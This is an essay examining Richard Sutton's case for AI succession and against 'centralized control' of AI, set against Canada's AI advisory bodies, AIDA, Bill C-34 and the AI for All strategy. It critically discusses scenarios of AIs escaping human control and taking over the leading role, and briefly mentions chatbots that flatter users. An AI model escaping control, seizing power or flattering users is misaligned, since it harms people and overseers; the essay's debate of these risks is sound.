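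### From the age of design to AI succession

The second half of the 2025 title refers to a very long history, which Sutton drew in his 2015 slides as a timeline from the Big Bang to superintelligence. He divided the part since life began into two ages. In the Age of Replicators, the most prominent things on Earth are those that copy themselves, such as bacteria, trees and people. They can do this without understanding how they work, as when a parent makes a child without knowing how a brain works. In the Age of Design, the most prominent things were designed by makers who understood them well enough to change them on purpose.

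AI matters so much in this story because it would make intelligence itself a designed thing. The 2015 slides give the steps that lead from there to AI succession, Sutton's view that AI will in time take over the leading role from humans:

1. People are biological machines, so researchers will eventually work out how human intelligence functions.
2. Designers can then improve on it. They can use materials that evolution never had, test ideas much faster, and make large changes where evolution could only make small ones.
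3. Money will push them to do so. There are too many independent actors for anyone to forbid it successfully.
4. The resulting AIs will not all be under human control, and "conventional humans will be less important".

Sutton then told his listeners to lose their "sense of entitlement" and include AIs in their "circle of empathy".

By 2025 his tone had become more celebratory. Ground News' *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* (2025) carries a BetaKit summary in which he urges people to face AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In the talk, he also argued against centralized control. He seems to have given versions of the same talk elsewhere. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) describes a September speech on the science, politics and philosophy of AI. In the abstract for *The future of AI*, a February 2026 talk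 at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) called AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

"Inevitable" is a stronger claim than Sutton made in 2015, when he put the chance that human-level AI would eventually happen at about 90% and named human self-destruction as the main way it might not. The third step is the most doubtful. For now, only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so fewer actors would have to agree than he implies in his slides.

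Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will probably happen. Whether people should welcome it depends on what the successors are like. A parent can be proud of a child who surpasses them, but would feel differently about one who harmed the rest of the family. In 2015 Sutton addressed this by calling for social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to ensure that sharing power "works out well". That seems to me a more careful position than simple pride, though it leaves a great deal of work to do. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, his counterparts at Canada's other two national institutes, take the danger much more seriously. Hemmadi (2025) notes in *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* that both have warned of catastrophe if AI goes rogue, an argument Sutton does not accept.

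### Do the mathematical results of 2026 refute him?

Sutton praises experience but has a low opinion of LLMs. In Singapore he predicted that people would come to see them as a "momentary fixation". That August, in the abstract Amii published for his talk on the OaK design, he wrote that AI had largely "lost its way" as it became a huge industry. When he lectured at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026, The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) described him as a contrarian known for criticising "large-scale pretraining", the text-prediction stage of an LLM's training.

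The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in September 2025, gave the most persuasive version of the argument. In his summary, LLMs can't learn on the job, so however large they become, AI will need a new design that can. Agents with that design will learn as they go, like any animal, and will make LLMs obsolete.

Then LLM-based systems began solving major open problems in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts over an error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). The following month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). That problem, which concerns which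 algebraic formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently, had been open since the late 1970s. These results are very hard to explain if human data had left LLMs close to their limit.

Sutton could reply that the proofs are early products of the era of experience, and that text prediction deserves only part of the credit for them. Companies usually train their leading LLMs further with reinforcement learning, which suits mathematics well because software can check a proof and turn the result into a reward.

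Sutton's June 2026 claim about discovery fits this reply. He described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. Suppose a model writes 1,000 attempted proofs and two are correct. Generating the proofs is variation, using a proof checker to find the two correct ones is evaluation, and keeping those two and building on them is selective retention. Without a checker, the correct proofs are never identified, and the novelty, in Sutton's phrase, "flickers into existence" and then disappears.

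Sutton's claim concerns systems that learn only by imitating examples (supervised learning) and do not evaluate what they produce. He did not apply it to every system that contains an LLM. He listed AlphaFold, the mathematics system AlphaProof, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code among systems already "capable of true creativity and true discovery". Three years earlier, in Edmonton, he had used AlphaFold as an example of a mere tool.

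The reply preserves his claim about discovery but makes his harsher remarks about LLMs harder to defend. These systems learned first from human writing and then from rewards, and the combination worked extremely well. Patel had pressed him on this possibility, that LLMs might serve as a foundation for what comes next. Nobody has shown that an agent starting without human text could prove comparable theorems, so the human data looks more like a useful start than a mistake.

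The mathematical results provide little evidence either way about continual learning. The rules for checking a proof don't change, so a model can do superb mathematics even if it learns nothing after training. Sutton's approach should have an advantage where conditions do change. LLMs may cope with some of these changes by keeping notes and rereading them, without updating the network itself. If that proves good enough for most jobs, much of the practical case for Sutton's alternative would disappear.

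After founding Oak Lab, Sutton told Sequoia Capital that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is milder than his earlier phrase "momentary fixation". It is hard to say what that fraction measures, but it is a large concession from someone who expects the world to outgrow LLMs.

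## What does Sutton say about AI policy, and what is Canada doing?

Sutton thinks governments should do very little to restrict AI. In the policy part of his 2025 Upper Bound talk, he objected to pauses in AI development, safety requirements and limits on computing power, which he groups as centralized control. Hemmadi, drawing on BetaKit's report of the talk, writes that Sutton attributed these proposals to fear and compared them to efforts to control populations, such as speech restrictions and tariffs.

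His alternative is decentralized cooperation, in which many parties with different goals work together for mutual benefit and none dominates. The parties may be people or machines, according to the BetaKit summary on Ground News. A market works roughly this way. A baker can buy a table from a carpenter without sharing the carpenter's goals, and no government has to tell either of them what to make.

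Sutton gave a fuller version in Singapore two weeks later. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) quotes him as saying, "So many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control." He called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world" and warned that central authorities may abuse their power or bring "sclerotic friction" into people's lives.

That September, at a forum in Heidelberg, a reporter asked him about a proposal by United Nations advisers for a framework on artificial general intelligence. He strongly opposed it. *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025), from the Bulgarian news agency BTA, quotes him as saying that it is "far too early for regulation about AI" and that "you want permissionless innovation". The phrase usually means that people may build and release new things without first asking an authority. Sutton, who told BTA that he holds libertarian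 views, asked who would be in control if anyone were. He said it would be some government, perhaps the American one under Donald Trump.

Sutton restated the position in the abstract for his February 2026 talk in Los Angeles, writing that "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people" and that both should avoid centralized control "based on fear/safety". By joining the two words with a slash, he treats fear and safety as the same motive, although people can take precautions, such as wearing seat belts, without being especially afraid.

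These are general remarks about AI policy. Sutton made the first of them in Edmonton, but the published accounts of that talk mention no Canadian bill or agency.

### Who benefits from fear?

In a Shanghai speech four days before the Heidelberg interview, Sutton also said that certain organizations and people who benefit from fear of AI exaggerate and stoke it, as the Shanghai government reported. This claim has some support. In September 2026 the heads of some of the biggest AI companies called for action on AI's risks, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), and strict rules may suit large firms that can afford to comply with them. But opponents of regulation often have money at stake too, including Sutton now that he has a start-up, and neither side's interests are evidence of whether the danger is real.

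The claim fits Yoshua Bengio's latest call for safety especially badly. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) reports that Bengio recently wrote an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving. Scott connects the letter with efforts to buy time for regulation, but Bengio is asking individuals to make a choice, which requires no central authority.

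### Are controls on AI like controls on people?

The comparison with speech restrictions and tariffs works best for rules that bind researchers. A government that stops a scientist from publishing an algorithm is restricting speech, and export controls on computer chips hinder trade much as tariffs do. The comparison works less well for safety requirements, because a regulator who makes a company test a chatbot before selling it is treating the chatbot as a product, like a medicine or an aircraft.

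The comparison would be stronger if AIs had interests of their own, and Sutton thinks some of them might. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton asked at a 2023 University of Toronto conference whether AIs must always be tools or could sometimes be more like free individuals. But Sutton made an exception there for systems such as self-driving vehicles, and in Heidelberg he said that most current AI merely computes and is not truly intelligent. If he is right about that, today's rules restrain companies and their products, and the argument about the freedom of minds applies only to future machines of a different kind.

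He also uses one name for very different measures. A pause stops everybody, a safety requirement stops only those who fail it, and a computing limit affects only the largest projects. Oak Lab's planned 20-watt agent would fit under almost any computing limit a government is likely to set.

Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio argue from how much harm AI could do, and both have signed public letters warning of it. Sutton told BetaKit that the concerns are "overblown" (*New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, 2025). His greatest fear is that AI will become a scapegoat for the world's problems, and he said he was disappointed that fellow researchers were contributing to this.

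He gave a more substantial reply in Singapore. He blamed the dangers of AI on people and said of AIs that "we ought to change the world in which they live". He argued that someone who grows up where cooperation isn't rewarded will not cooperate, so people should make a world in which AIs find cooperation natural.

This depends heavily on AIs continuing to need other parties. The baker and the carpenter cooperate partly because each has something the other wants and can walk away from a bad deal. An AI far more capable than people might want very little from them. Sutton also told the Shanghai audience that power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents, which makes the problem worse. That seems unlikely to lead to a world without a dominant power unless the most intelligent agents are numerous and fairly evenly matched.

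In Heidelberg he compared the world he wants to a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete and none completely dominates. Reefs show that a system can last without a ruler, but they are less encouraging about individual safety, because larger fish eat most of the small ones.

### Can cooperation deal with accidents?

Even if no AI turns against people, accidents can harm someone who never agreed to take the risk. Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 million by releasing an agent early, with a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $5 billion. The expected harm is $50 million, five times the gain. The company and its customers can cooperate perfectly and still go ahead, because the people who would be harmed have no part in the deal.

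A defender of permissionless innovation could answer that the victims can sue. If the company expects to pay for all the damage, it faces an expected bill of $50 million, so it waits. This approach is fairly decentralized because it requires courts but not anyone's permission in advance.

It fails when the damage exceeds the company's assets. If the company has only $500 million, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is just $5 million and an early release looks profitable again. Compulsory insurance might close the gap, but then an authority would be imposing a safety requirement. So decentralized cooperation can probably cope with ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for the catastrophes that worry Hinton and Bengio.

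Sutton's remarks about chatbots overlook the same third parties. He accepts that people should worry about users believing a chatbot's errors, but told BetaKit that this is "a problem with people being gullible" and not really with the technology. That may be a fair reply when someone follows bad advice about their own diet, but it doesn't address the harm to a patient whose nurse believed a chatbot about a dose.

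He is more cautious about weapons. He told BetaKit that he wouldn't work on military AI and added, "We shouldn't be eager to make force-projecting AI." A researcher can decline such work, but countries that fear their rivals will build these weapons usually want an agreement and a way to verify it. Sutton's account of cooperation includes little about how they would get one.

### When does regulation stop being too early?

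Canada's first attempt at a general AI law provides some support for Sutton's view that regulation is premature. The federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. By September 2023, officials were consulting on a voluntary code for generative AI to fill the gap until the act passed, according to *Meeting summaries*, a record of the federal Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence kept by the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). In April 2023, council members had passed on start-ups' fears that even small experiments would carry a heavy compliance burden.

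At the same April meeting, though, members said that Canada had to regulate faster because AI's abilities had passed a threshold. AIDA died in January 2025 without becoming law. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes it as Canada's first attempt at comprehensive national AI legislation.

Sutton's forecasts make waiting to regulate AI look risky. In March 2025 he gave BetaKit the same odds for human-like AI as in his 2015 slides, including a 25% chance by 2030. Officials told the council that they expected to spend about two years consulting on AIDA's first regulations after Parliament passed it. If Parliament took up a new bill in January 2027, spent two years on it and then allowed two years for regulations, the rules would start in January 2031. By Sutton's estimate, there is at least a 25% chance that human-like AI would arrive before the rules did.

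In the accounts of these talks, Sutton names no event or ability that would make regulation timely. In Heidelberg he also said he didn't know how anyone could regulate something genuinely intelligent. Together, these remarks leave no good time to regulate AI, because he thinks it is too early before AI is intelligent and doesn't know how it could be done afterwards.

The second remark does point to a real difficulty, and his own research makes it easier to see. A regulator can test a fixed model before release and expect the same model to be in use a year later, but an agent that learns continually may pass the test and behave quite differently within months. Regulators would have to monitor it in use or limit what it can do, and they have less experience with that than with pre-release testing. It would be sensible to start working on the problem before such agents are common.

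### Sutton's time as a federal adviser

Sutton once had a formal role in federal AI policy. On May 14, 2019, the Government of Canada (2019) named him to its new Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, along with Hinton and 13 others, including Bengio as co-chair. The government listed Sutton as Amii's Chief Science Advisor, so he held that post by then, and the Canaccord biography from that year probably left it out.

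The council's job was largely economic. In *Element AI’s Yoshua Bengio and RBC’s Foteini Agrafioti to co-chair government panel*, Schwartz (2019) pointed out that the council would set up a group on commercializing Canadian AI, and that Google in effect had two seats, through Hinton and Sutton's job at DeepMind.

In its first year, the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence also advised in its *Annual report 2019–20* that public trust in AI would take more than industry standards, and that regulation and legislation "have to play a key role". That advice fits poorly with Sutton's later speeches. He may have disagreed at the time, because the council reported as a group, or his views may have hardened since.

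Sutton is no longer a member. ISED's *Member biographies* now lists Cam Linke, who joined in April 2022. Ottawa has also set up three newer bodies, and people from Amii have served on two.

| Federal body | Launched | Main task | Members from Amii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence | May 2019 | Economic growth and Canadian values in AI | Sutton at first, now Linke |
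| Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | February 2025 | Risks from AI and how to address them | Adam White |
| AI Strategy Task Force | September 2025 (now finished) | Proposals for a new national strategy | Michael Bowling |
| National Council on Artificial Intelligence | October 2026 | Advice on how the strategy should develop | None |

Bengio chairs the ten-member safety group. According to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*, the group also helps set research priorities for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024. One member, White, is Amii's scientific director. He studied under Sutton and works on reinforcement learning, so he knows the research programme well, though he may not share Sutton's politics.

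Bowling, Sutton's co-author on the Alberta Plan, was one of 26 people on the task force. They had 30 days to make recommendations, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders*.

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the National Council on October 2, 2026. The official list of its 13 members includes Bengio but not Sutton (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Gillian Hadfield, who moderated Sutton's 2023 session in Toronto, is also a member. Many of the others come from business and investment (Riehl, *Federal government launches new national AI council*, 2026).

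Sutton's absence from the council doesn't necessarily reflect his views on AI safety, since Hinton, who is much closer to Bengio on safety, isn't on it either. Carney has asked the members for advice on adopting AI faster and building Canadian companies, as well as on making AI safer, but ministers still make the decisions.

### How much control does Canada want?

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's national AI strategy, AI for All, on June 4, 2026. He presented it as a response to slow AI adoption, with new laws, investments and programmes over five years (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Carney launches ‘AI for all’ strategy*, it aims to add $200 billion in economic growth and 250,000 AI-related jobs, and to raise adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026)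 called the document "light on timelines and details".

Protecting Canadians is the first of the strategy's six pillars. The others cover skills, adoption, Canadian-controlled infrastructure, the growth of Canadian companies and international partnerships. Very little of the strategy is centralized control in Sutton's sense. In its 2024 budget, the federal government also favoured development over safety, promising $2 billion for computing capacity and $50 million for the AI Safety Institute. Its code of conduct for advanced generative AI is voluntary and had 46 signatories by March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025).

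Bill C-34, which the government introduced on June 10, 2026, comes closer to what Sutton opposes. It would give the companies behind AI chatbots a legal duty to act responsibly. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, interviewed two supporters who wanted more. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada said the bill's effect would depend heavily on the details, and the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wanted Ottawa to go further on chatbots that flatter their users. Sutton's general argument seems to count against the bill because it is a safety requirement. But the bill concerns products that he doesn't regard as truly intelligent, and it neither pauses research nor limits computing power.

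Sutton evidently accepts some kinds of government involvement. His research chair is federally funded, and he told BetaKit that governments could train people better for future work. He might also have some sympathy for Canada's wish to own more of its computing. In Heidelberg he spoke approvingly of a world in which no nation dominates the others, which is easier to maintain if the computers are not all in one or two countries.

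Sutton and the Canadian government disagree more about sharing research. In Singapore, he said his non-profit, Openmind, would probably put its headquarters there, although its existing lab was in Canada. He explained that some countries make AI institutes sign non-disclosure forms to keep research from certain other countries, and that Singapore does not. "No country can dominate and control this research output," he said of Openmind's work.

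NUS News does not report Sutton naming Canada as one of the restrictive countries, but it is an obvious candidate because Ottawa has restricted Huawei, which gave Openmind money. His reference to restrictive countries is probably the closest he comes in these remarks to criticising a Canadian policy. The federal Advisory Council had faced the same conflict in November 2021, when Canada's intelligence service briefed it on research security. Members wanted to protect Canadian research and data while keeping the country's commitments to open science.

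### Where Amii stands

Amii hosted Sutton's 2025 talk and published the recording, but its chief executive, Cam Linke, talks about government quite differently from Sutton. When Linke joined the Advisory Council, he said it was crucial for governments to make "informed decisions that guide the development of the technology", according to Amii's *Cam Linke Joins National AI Advisory Council* (2022). This could cover anything from research grants to strict regulation, but wanting governments to guide a technology is different from asking for permissionless innovation.

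In September 2025, a week before Sutton's Heidelberg interview, Linke discussed Canada's prospects with the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon. Linke wanted more capital for start-ups and more Canadian customers, to give trained people a reason to stay. He thought Canada could create half of "the next ten Googles". Amii's *Canadian AI at a “hinge moment of history”* (2025) also names trust as a goal, including trust that people use AI responsibly. Its account of the conversation does not mention pauses, computing limits or a new AI law.

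Linke's priorities are close to those of AI for All, which is unsurprising for the head of an institute that relies on public money and helps carry out federal strategy. Sutton can be blunter because his advisory post doesn't require him to negotiate with ministers.
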